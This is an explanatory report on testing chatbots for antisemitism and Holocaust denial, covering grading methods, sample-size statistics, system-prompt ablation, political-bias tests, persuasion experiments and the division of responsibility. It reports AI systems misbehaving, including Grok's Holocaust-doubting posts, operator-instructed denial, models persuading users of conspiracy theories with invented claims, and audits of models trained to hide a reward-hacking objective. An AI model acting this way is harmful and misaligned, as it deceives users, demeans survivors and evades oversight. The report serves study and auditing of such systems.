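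Agreement ratings are easy to count, but few people use a chatbot that way. The ADL's next study, its AI Index of January 2026, used five formats and found that models did best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents, so the 2025 format may have made them look better than they were. A test's format can also make a chatbot appear biased. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticises a Washington Post test for forcing chatbots to answer political questions in 30 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a second point of view.

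Chatbots' handling of antisemitism can also vary by language. In March 2026, ADL researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts in English and Persian. All four rejected antisemitic ideas less effectively in Persian, according to ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026). One prompt described American policy with a derogatory Persian word meaning "Jewlike", and the Persian answers mostly treated it as a political science question. When asked whether Iran spreads antisemitism, one chatbot called it state policy in English, while a Persian answer that The Jerusalem Post quotes described only a boundary that was "sometimes blurred". The Iranian government's record is clearer than that answer suggests, since its foreign ministry hosted a conference in Tehran in 2006 that gave Holocaust deniers a platform.

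The size of the Persian study is uncertain. The ADL counts 800 answers, but the design described in The Algemeiner's *Silicon Valley’s Language Models Don’t Debunk Persian Language Antisemitism, Report Says* (four chatbots, eight prompts, two languages, ten repetitions) would produce 640. Chatbots from four competing companies had the same weakness, so less safety training in Persian is a likelier explanation than four separate decisions to mislead Iranians.

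### Fixing the conditions

Before collecting answers, the tester records the model's version, the date, the system prompt, the randomness setting and whether the chatbot can search the web, because any of these could change the answers. The tester then asks each question in a new conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

The right system prompt for a test depends on whose conduct is in question. If testers suspect the operator, they should test the public product with the operator's instructions in place. To learn what the model maker contributed, they run the model without those instructions.

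Web search can be a separate cause. Adler reports in *You can't always trust AI to detect and counter antisemitism and extremism* that Morgan Clark, a researcher at the ADL, described a chatbot that answered a prompt about the Holocaust by citing an antisemitic article from The Unz Review. If the article came from a search, the developer's fault lies in its choice of sources, and retraining the model might not help.

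### Grading the answers

Graders sort each answer into categories the tester chose in advance, such as accurate, evasive, distorting and denying. Historians are the best graders of answers about atrocities, but they are slow and expensive. Most large tests therefore use a second language model with written grading instructions, and the tester should compare a sample of its grades with historians' grades.

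Model graders are at least consistent with one another. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of pairs of answers when judging whether a chatbot had treated two political sides alike. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. But two models trained on much the same text can agree because they make the same mistake.

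When biased outputs are rare, most of the answers a grader flags can be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers deny the Holocaust, and the grader catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags about 1,094 answers, but fewer than one in ten of those are denials. People therefore have to read the flagged answers, as Migliarini's team did with Grok's posts, and also a random sample of the rest to estimate how many denials the grader missed.

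Keyword searches are cruder still. For the ADL's *The Safety Divide*, researchers gave ten prompts to 17 open-weight models, ten times each. They reported harmful content in 14 per cent of the answers to a request for Holocaust denial material. Their software looked for words such as "kill", "murder" and "racist". Such a search can flag an accurate account of the Holocaust, which can hardly avoid the word "murder", and miss a polished denial that uses none of these words. The ADL also had people review answers, but it acknowledges that some classifications may be wrong.

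The same study combined refusals, evasions and harmful content into a "guardrail score". Microsoft's Phi-4 did best with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3 did worst with 57. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would have scored 99, but only because it refused nearly everything, so the ADL left it out of most results. Of the two closed OpenAI models included for comparison, GPT-4o scored 94 and the newer GPT-5 scored 75. The ADL suggests this may be because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial, safe answers where GPT-4o would have refused. A score like this can rank a good explanation of why an antisemitic claim is false below a refusal, even though the explanation is more useful to a reader.

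### What a count can support

Suppose a tester collects 500 answers and finds no denials. The true rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot denies the Holocaust at a rate p, and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no denials in n answers is

P(no denials) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With n at 500, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.006, so testers usually report that the rate is below 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A chatbot with a rate of 0.6 per cent would still produce about 600 denials in 100,000 replies.

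If none of n answers contains a denial, the upper limit on the denial rate is approximately 3 ÷ n. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would therefore need about 300,000 answers with no denials. Few outsiders have the resources to collect and grade that many, but the company running the chatbot already has the replies.

The independence assumption often fails. Fifty repetitions of ten questions give 500 answers but test only ten questions, and an eleventh might produce denial every time. The ADL's figure of 14 per cent has a similar weakness. It corresponds to about 24 of 170 answers, and treating these as independent gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 10 to 20 per cent. But the answers came from 17 models, and ten answers from one model tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where each model always behaves the same way, there are only 17 independent observations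 and the range widens to roughly 4 to 37 per cent. The study therefore can't establish much about open-weight models in general, even if its keywords are reliable, and the ADL itself calls it exploratory.

### Finding the cause by ablation

An ablation, such as xAI's test of Grok's instructions, is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of last month's chatbot with this month's, because the developer may have changed several things between the two versions. If denials fall sharply when the tester removes one line of the system prompt and changes nothing else, that line was necessary for most of them.

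The results are easy to misread when lines reinforce each other, as they seem to have done in Grok's prompt. Take these invented rates for a system prompt with two suspicious lines:

| Lines present | Answers that deny the atrocity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% |
| Line A only | 1% |
| Line B only | 1% |
| Both | 12% |

Removing line A lowers the rate by 11 percentage points, and so does removing line B. Anyone who blames each line for 11 points has explained 22 points of a 12-point problem. What the two lines do together, beyond their separate effects, is called the interaction:

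interaction = 12 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 10.1 points

Most of the denials therefore come from the combination of the two lines, not from either line alone. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, would assign 5.95 points to each line, but this equal split is only a convention. If two employees each wrote one line and tested it alone, each saw a denial rate of 1 per cent. The most important mistake was then made by a third person, who combined the lines without testing the result.

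Redundant lines can cause the opposite mistake. If either line alone produces the full 12 per cent, removing just one changes nothing, so a tester who removes them one at a time will conclude that both are harmless.

Testing every combination of lines avoids both traps, but the number of combinations doubles with each added line. The text that xAI's software appended to Grok's instructions in July 2025 had eleven lines, which makes 2,048 combinations. At 500 answers per combination, that is just over a million answers. Testing each line alone and in every pair takes only 66 versions. That would catch the invented example above but miss an effect that needs three lines together, and xAI blamed three lines after running ablations.

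The same method works on other parts of a chatbot. The tester can turn off web search, or give the same instructions to several models to see how much one model's weak safeguards contribute. Model makers also measure how readily their models state falsehoods when an operator tells them to. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to state a known falsehood because the system prompt requires it, provided the model rates the likely harm as small. Gab relied on this kind of obedience, although the harm from Holocaust denial is not small.

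Ablation can't settle whether somebody wanted the output. For that, investigators need drafts, messages and earlier test results.

### The ADL's AI Index

The ADL tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama in more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes 37 subcategories, grouped as anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist or extremist. Researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images, and both people and models graded the answers. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100. Gizmodo reports that Grok was the least equipped to counter antisemitic and extremist claims.

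The Index measures how well a chatbot counters hateful ideas, so Claude's score of 80 doesn't mean that 20 per cent of its answers were antisemitic. The Jewish news agency JNS reports that models scored higher for refusing a harmful request and explaining why. A bland summary of an antisemitic document therefore loses points even if the chatbot adds no hatred of its own. But some models responded to fairly simple requests by writing video scripts that blamed economic collapses on "Jewish-controlled central banks", an old conspiracy theory with no basis in fact. On average, the models refuted Holocaust denial and traditional anti-Jewish claims better than extremist material.

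Clark told Adler that the research "doesn't answer why some models did better than others". She suspects Anthropic's concern for safety helped Claude, but the ADL did not test that. Grok's poor result could likewise reflect deliberate choices, neglect, or a design that favours compliance, but it does give xAI notice of the problem.

Critics object mainly to the anti-Zionist category. Clark says the ADL's definition of antisemitism includes both anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist elements. Gizmodo inserted a note into its report on the Index saying that the two are different. Rutgers CSRR (2025), a law-school centre on security, race and rights, traces the ADL's approach to a 1974 project on "the New Antisemitism", which it accuses of conflating criticism of Israel with hatred of Jews. The centre has its own position, and writes sympathetically of scholarship that treats Israel as a settler colonial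 state.

Some test items can be graded without settling this dispute. ADL researchers sometimes changed "the Jews" to "Zionists" in a statement that blamed Jews for the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both versions are false, since al-Qaeda carried out the attacks, and a chatbot that rejects only the first has failed to detect an obvious rewording. An item about the politics of Israel is much harder to grade without taking a side. Publishing separate scores for the three groups lets readers who reject the ADL's definition use the results on Holocaust denial.

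### Tests of political neutrality

Companies have their own reasons to publish tests of political bias. Anthropic publicised Claude's neutrality while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The tests concern ordinary politics, but they detect several chatbot behaviours relevant to hateful output.

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 American topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers for five faults:

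- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing without good reason

Grok amplified the hostility in hostile threads, and the Chinese models refused, without justification, to answer questions about Tiananmen. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, with scores about 30 per cent lower for the GPT-5 models. Even OpenAI's own reference answers did not score zero. Charged questions caused the most bias, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones.

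OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand were political, for example, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean that 10 per cent of political replies were biased. The estimate also allows for up to 100,000 biased replies in every billion.

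Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines "bias" and mainly tests for behaviours it wants to stop, such as a chatbot acting as if it had opinions. The list of these behaviours does amount to a working definition, but one that OpenAI chose itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI developed the framework mainly for English and for American politics. The test also excludes web search.

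Anthropic instead wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions. A chatbot gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
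| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

The third column matters because Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change the result. Claude had instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had none, which may partly explain the gap between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the main test, including its own answers. Results were broadly similar when GPT-5 was the grader, though Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a disagreement about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one politely avoided the request, and Claude did not.

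Grok scored 96 per cent for political balance but came last in the ADL's Index from about the same period, because the two tests measure different things. A chatbot can help both American parties equally well and still write an antisemitic script on request, so a good score for political balance does not rebut evidence of hate.

Anthropic still included political even-handedness among the tests in a later system card, the document it publishes with a new model. Outside testing has also continued, sometimes with less informative measures. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Forum AI found that 90 per cent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error. The 90 per cent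 figure combines three faults, so it can't be used as a rate of bias.

### Who decides what is neutral

In both companies' tests, the developer chose the topics, wrote the standard and supplied the grader. Stanford's business school describes an alternative, in which members of the public rated how slanted a chatbot's answers seemed. A small change to the prompt then made many models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. Andy Hall, one of the researchers, reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in almost all the models on these questions.

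Public ratings suit questions of policy, where citizens have as good a claim as a company to decide what is fair. They are a poor standard for history, because if most people in a country believed that a massacre never happened, they would see a chatbot's accurate account of it as slanted. Hall himself distinguishes cases that call for neutrality from those where a chatbot must take a position to seek the truth.

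Anthropic similarly asks Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. There is a consensus that the Holocaust happened, so a test that rewarded equal treatment of historians and deniers would penalise an honest chatbot. Tests of atrocity denial therefore need a factual standard, such as a sourced list of facts established by historians.

### Looking for bias that a developer hides

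The simplest approach is to ask the chatbot. In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) asked four chatbots how their developers had trained them for fairness. All four mentioned filtering or balancing the training data. The researchers concede that a chatbot is only repeating words but believe the answers still reflect training priorities. The answers may reflect those priorities, but a developer who trains a model to be biased can also train it to describe itself as fair.

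Comparing versions is more reliable. An outsider asks the same questions every week and looks for a sudden change, as the New York Times did with Grok's successive prompts. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in denials from 1 to 3 per cent, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for a false alarm, a tester needs about 770 answers from each version. Once testers know when the answers changed, investigators can ask the developer what it altered at that time. Anthropic published its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* so that others could check and rerun the test, but a developer can train a model to pass published questions, so testers should keep some questions secret.

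Published system prompts make an instruction like Gab's harder to hide, and outsiders with access to the model can run ablations on them. Anthropic publishes the prompt for its own Claude app, though companies that build on Claude write their own. But a published prompt doesn't show what fine-tuning did to the weights, and it leaves out any text that other code adds before the model receives it. The lines that xAI blamed for Grok's praise of Hitler were added this way, so people reading the published prompt could not see them. A better safeguard would be a dated log of the complete text that reaches the model, with users' private details removed, which an independent auditor could compare with the published prompt.

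The closest thing to a trial of methods for detecting bias in the weights is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring models that developers use in training, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it did not belong, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they found the hidden objective by searching the data, probing the model's behaviour and examining its internal features. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

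Most outsiders who investigate Grok or Gab AI are in the fourth team's position. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek's are easier to audit because anyone can examine the weights, but DeepSeek has not released its full training data. A single experiment with four teams can't give a reliable success rate, and the teams knew there was something to find, which is rarely true outside a laboratory.

*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave an automated investigator various tools, but some that worked well in isolation did not help it much in a full audit. How easily it found the behaviour also depended on how they had planted it, and extra training not to reveal the behaviour made it harder to find. A developer determined to hide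 a bias could use such training too. An audit that finds nothing therefore does not rule out a hidden bias, just as 500 answers without a denial do not rule out denials, and nobody yet knows how to calculate an upper limit for the audit. The training data and internal messages that would settle the matter are not visible to an auditor who has only the chat window, and it usually takes a regulator, a court or a whistleblower to get them from the developer.

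## What biased chatbots do to the beliefs of their users

How much blame a developer deserves for a hateful or denialist chatbot depends partly on the harm it does. The most obvious harm is that users believe it. Researchers test this by measuring people's opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot with a known bias. Because opinions can drift for other reasons, most of these experiments also assign some people at random to a neutral chatbot or an unrelated conversation:

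effect = average change with the biased chatbot − average change in the comparison group

Unless another scale is given, a "point" below is one step on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Chatbots with a political slant

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without knowing which. The researchers created the slant with added instructions, much as Gab did. In one task, participants learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services and could revise their budget after discussing it with the chatbot.

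The slant often moved people away from their own party's positions. On topics that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who talked to the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift, compared with Democrats who talked to the neutral one. They also cut education's share of their budgets by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 percentage points. The three versions used similar persuasive techniques but stressed different things, such as security or fairness.

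Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, and few people have firm views on covenant marriage. Firmer preferences seem to change less. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

A slanted account can influence readers even if every sentence in it is true. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries, and others read accurate summaries that GPT-4o wrote with a liberal, conservative or default framing. On a five-point scale, the liberal version moved readers' opinions on related issues 0.21 points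 to the left compared with the Wikipedia group's, and the conservative version moved them 0.11 points to the right. Even the default version moved them 0.10 points to the left.

These effects are small, the researchers measured them right after the reading, and neither event was an atrocity. But the experiment supports the concern that Chinese models can mislead through emphasis alone. A test that counts only false statements would have passed all of GPT-4o's summaries.

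### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers instructed 19 models to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

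The team also measured what instructions and further training each contributed.

| What changed | Persuasion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to use many facts, instead of a basic instruction to persuade | 10.6 points instead of 8.3 | For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% with other instructions |
| A second model picked the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 points more | 2.2 percentage points fewer accurate claims |
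| Fine-tuning on earlier successful conversations (open-weight models) | No clear change | 4.9 percentage points more accurate claims |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o, compared with its August 2024 version | 3.5 points more | 12.5 percentage points fewer accurate claims |

The method in the second row selected among the chatbot's replies without changing its weights. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg describes this as fine-tuning very small models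 to match huge ones. But the small model needed a large one to choose its replies.

Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, whereas information about the individual user added less than half a point. In the most persuasive combination of conditions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs short of true ones.

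Holocaust denial often imitates this style. Grok's post about Zyklon B and ventilation at Auschwitz consisted of technical detail that few readers could check.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talk with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 per cent among those the chatbot argued with about their theory, and hardly changed among those who discussed an unrelated topic. The effect lasted at least two months.

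*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same method works in reverse. The study asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91 per cent of the theories false.

| Model | Belief after arguments for | Belief after arguments against | False claims when arguing for |
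|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed by fine-tuning | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

These experiments had no control group that talked about something else. But a general drift in opinion would move both groups the same way, so it can't explain why the two groups in the first row ended up 25.7 points further apart. The averages also don't show that large shifts were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it.

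OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, since the standard model promoted the theory in 97 per cent of conversations. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect by about two-thirds. It then sometimes argued against the theory, and it was less persuasive even when it argued for it. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

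GPT-5.2 went further without any instruction about accuracy. When told to promote the theory and permitted to invent evidence, it mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. An operator who wants denial will not add the instruction about accuracy. The result matters for responsibility because it shows that a model maker can build in resistance to an operator like Gab.

People were more cautious about what they would post. After a chatbot argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for one, that proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could have been due to chance. The posts were mock ones that nobody published.

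### The study of antisemitic beliefs

In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested whether prejudice makes such beliefs harder to correct. The ADL supported the study. One of the study's six statements was that the evidence for the Holocaust is "unreliable or exaggerated", which is close to the view Gab gave its chatbot Arya. About 11 per cent of the initial sample of 2,432 Americans rated this false statement more likely true than not.

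The experiment involved 1,224 people who endorsed at least one of the statements. Some discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue against it. Others talked to Claude about working from home. A third group had the same conversation about working from home and then read a message that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no counter-evidence.

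Arguing against the belief reduced it by 13.1 points more than the unrelated conversation did, and by 9.3 points more than the label did. The label therefore reduced belief by only about 4 points more than the unrelated conversation. The pattern held for each of the six theories, including the one about the Holocaust, though the effect was weaker among people who believed most strongly in such theories overall.

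The researchers contacted participants again after five to six weeks, and 896 replied. They estimate that 49 per cent of the effect remained. Among those who had argued with Claude, average belief started at 82.3, fell to 67.4, and had recovered only to 70.3 by the follow-up. The estimate is lower than these averages suggest, mainly because belief in the comparison group had also fallen by then.

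ADL's *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025) highlights a 25 per cent improvement in attitudes to Jews, but that figure applies only to the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view. Across the whole sample, attitudes did not clearly change.

Attempts at correction do not always work. In the thesis *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, most participants kept their original views.

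### Noticing the bias, warnings and corrections

In Fisher's experiment, 54 per cent of people who talked to a slanted chatbot recognised the slant. The researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports on 2,582 people who wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to continue their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most did not notice the bias. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* adds that three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warnings before or after the task did not reduce the shift in attitudes.

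*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT corrected a mistaken belief about economics held by each of 2,144 Americans. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, but by 0.86 among people who had first read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The people who read this warning argued back more, but ChatGPT was still most of the way as persuasive as it was in the control group.

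This warning worked by presenting the chatbot as opposed to the reader's political side. It would probably have less effect on people who share the chatbot's politics, and some of Gab's users may take its right-wing label as a recommendation. Because the chatbot in this experiment was truthful, the warning also made people's beliefs less accurate.

Specific correction works much better. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues in 2026, people who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory were told that it might have deceived them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in one experiment and 3.2 points below in the other. But the correction followed immediately, and the researchers did not measure belief again later. Grok's users got no comparable correction after it cast doubt on the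 Holocaust death toll in May 2025. Only people who asked again or happened to see a new reply would have learned the correct figure from Grok.

Participants had little reason to seek a correction themselves. In the same two experiments, they rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories as more persuasive in its arguments than the one that argued against them, and as no more biased. But a pooled analysis of all four experiments found better overall ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theories, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer the misleading one.

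### Atrocity denial and radicalisation

Direct evidence on atrocity denial is scarce. None of these experiments tested whether a chatbot could persuade people that an atrocity did not happen, and an ethics board would have good reason to hesitate before approving such a test. The ADL-supported study comes closest, but it tested arguments against denial. The 2026 experiments suggest that, among people who are unsure, arguments for a falsehood can work about as well as arguments against it. They did not test people who confidently accept the historical record, so they don't show that a denialist chatbot would move an ordinary user by 12 points. Torba's remark that most people believe whatever an AI model tells them goes well beyond this evidence.

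The experimental setting also differs from ordinary use. Participants consented, were usually paid, and in the 2026 experiments read between about 800 and 2,600 words from the chatbot. Grok's replies on X are far shorter. Hackenburg's team found that conversation persuaded 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone still shifted people's views by about 7 points. A single short reply probably persuades less, but people may see many of them over months, and none of these experiments lasted that long. The experiments also do not measure what people fail to learn when a chatbot leaves out the 1989 killings in Beijing.

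The evidence on radicalisation is weaker still. *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization (2026)* reports that persuasion made the beliefs of AI agents, not people, more extreme and slightly raised the agents' support for violent protest. Rabb and colleagues cite a British experiment in which 57 people became more prejudiced against Jews after reading the false story that Jews stayed away from work on 11 September 2001. In fact, many Jews died in the attacks. The experiment is evidence that one antisemitic falsehood can worsen attitudes, but it involved no chatbot, and becoming more prejudiced is very different from becoming violent.

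### Harm that needs no persuasion

An Auschwitz survivor will not believe a post saying that the camp's gas chambers were for disinfection, but to say this is to accuse survivors of lying about the murder of their own families. This is dignitary harm, an injury to a person's standing as someone others must treat as an equal. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that public hate speech causes this kind of harm by undermining its targets' assurance that they can live among others without facing contempt or exclusion. On his account, the harm is more than hurt feelings and can occur even if no reader's mind changes.

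Critics of this view argue that such harm is hard to measure, and that people who dislike a post can ignore it. The first point is fair, and the experiments above do not help, since they measured users' beliefs and not the effects on the people the output demeans. The second is less convincing when a chatbot posts in public. Grok and Gab AI both reply in other people's threads, where the people they demean may come across the posts without looking for them. The audience can also add to the abuse. *Examining AI-generated historical narratives and their reception* (Brolich and Neovesky, 2026) found much more hate speech and disinformation in comments on AI-made TikTok videos about the Holocaust than on those about the Black Death. This was a comparison between topics, so it does not show that AI caused the comments.

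A chatbot's output can insult people even though the program feels no contempt, because the contempt comes from the company. Gab's staff wrote an instruction to treat the Holocaust as exaggerated, and the company released the resulting chatbot to the public. When a chatbot invents a witness by mistake, the false statement may mislead a reader just as badly, and it may well hurt survivors, but nobody has chosen to demean them. A developer's intent therefore matters more to dignitary harm than to the harm of a false belief.

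The remedies also differ. Evidence can correct a reader who has come to doubt the Holocaust, but a survivor already knows the evidence. The survivor is owed removal of the post and an acknowledgement from the company responsible.

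## How responsibility divides among model maker, operator, platform and user

Several companies may have contributed to a chatbot's denialist post, so a survivor who wants it taken down and the wrong acknowledged first has to find out whom to ask. The chatbot can produce an apology, but it cannot pay compensation and did not decide to offer itself to the public, so responsibility has to rest with people and the companies they run.

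### Five tests of responsibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) finds three conditions in most accounts of moral responsibility. The person's conduct must have helped to cause the outcome, the person must have been able to consider the likely consequences, and the person must have acted freely. With chatbots, a company can contribute to an answer without controlling it, and more than one party may be able to stop it, so it helps to ask five questions:

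- causal contribution: would the answer, or its audience, have been different without this party?
- control: could the party decide what the chatbot would write on this subject?
- knowledge: did it know what was likely to happen, or have good reason to?
- intent: did it want this result?
- ability to prevent: could it have stopped the answer or its spread at a reasonable cost?

A party can be responsible without intent, since people also answer for carelessness. Intent makes the same act more blameworthy, while compulsion, such as by Chinese censorship law, makes it less so.

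### A denial with four parties to it

In a hypothetical case, a model maker publishes the weights of a language model with ordinary safety training and lets anyone use them for any purpose. An operator downloads the weights and writes a system prompt that presents the massacre at Babyn Yar as Soviet propaganda. A student asks the operator's chatbot on a social network what happened at Babyn Yar. It replies that the massacre was invented, and the network's recommendation software shows the reply to a million people. In reality, German forces and their auxiliaries shot 33,771 Jews at Babyn Yar on 29 and 30 September 1941. The figure comes from the killers' own report to Berlin.

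| Test | Model maker | Operator | Platform | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Supplied a model that could write the denial | Wrote the instruction behind it | Multiplied the audience | Asked a question |
| Control | None over this chatbot after release | Nearly complete | Over the spread, not the wording | Over the question only |
| Knowledge | That somebody would probably misuse the weights | Full | None until someone reports the post | None |
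| Intent | None | Wanted the denial | Wanted attention for posts in general | Wanted an answer |
| Ability to prevent | Stronger safeguards before release | Could delete one sentence | Could remove the post or stop recommending it | None |

The operator meets all five tests. The student is not to blame and is one of the people the operator wronged. The model maker and the platform are harder to judge.

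Causation can't settle how blame divides between model maker and operator. Suppose, as in the hypothetical Gab example, that a model denies an atrocity in 0.1 per cent of answers without the operator's instruction and in 91 per cent with it. Given the same instruction, a model with stronger safeguards would do so in 1 per cent. Either the operator, by leaving out the instruction, or the model maker, by building stronger safeguards, could then have prevented nearly all the denials.

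reduction from deleting the instruction = 91 − 0.1 = 90.9 points

reduction from stronger safeguards = 91 − 1 = 90 points

Either change would have prevented almost all the denials, so by this measure the two companies contributed about equally. But they differed in knowledge and intent. The operator chose which massacre to lie about and what lie to tell, while the model maker could foresee misuse but not who would do it or on what subject. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them, so the maker's weak safeguards do not reduce the operator's responsibility.

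Without this maker's model, the operator would probably have used another company's weights, since capable open-weight models are plentiful. This reduces what any one company could have prevented. But every model maker can offer the same defense, and if they all relied on it, none would have a reason to train against denial. A fairer standard is whether the maker took sensible precautions before release, such as testing the model with denialist instructions and publishing the results.

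According to Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), people normally blame a machine's operator if it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge. The chatbot in the Babyn Yar case worked as its operator intended, so this rule also points to the operator. A European company might instead build on a Chinese model in good faith. If the maker has not disclosed what the model leaves out about Tiananmen, and published tests have not made it plain, more of the fault lies with the maker.

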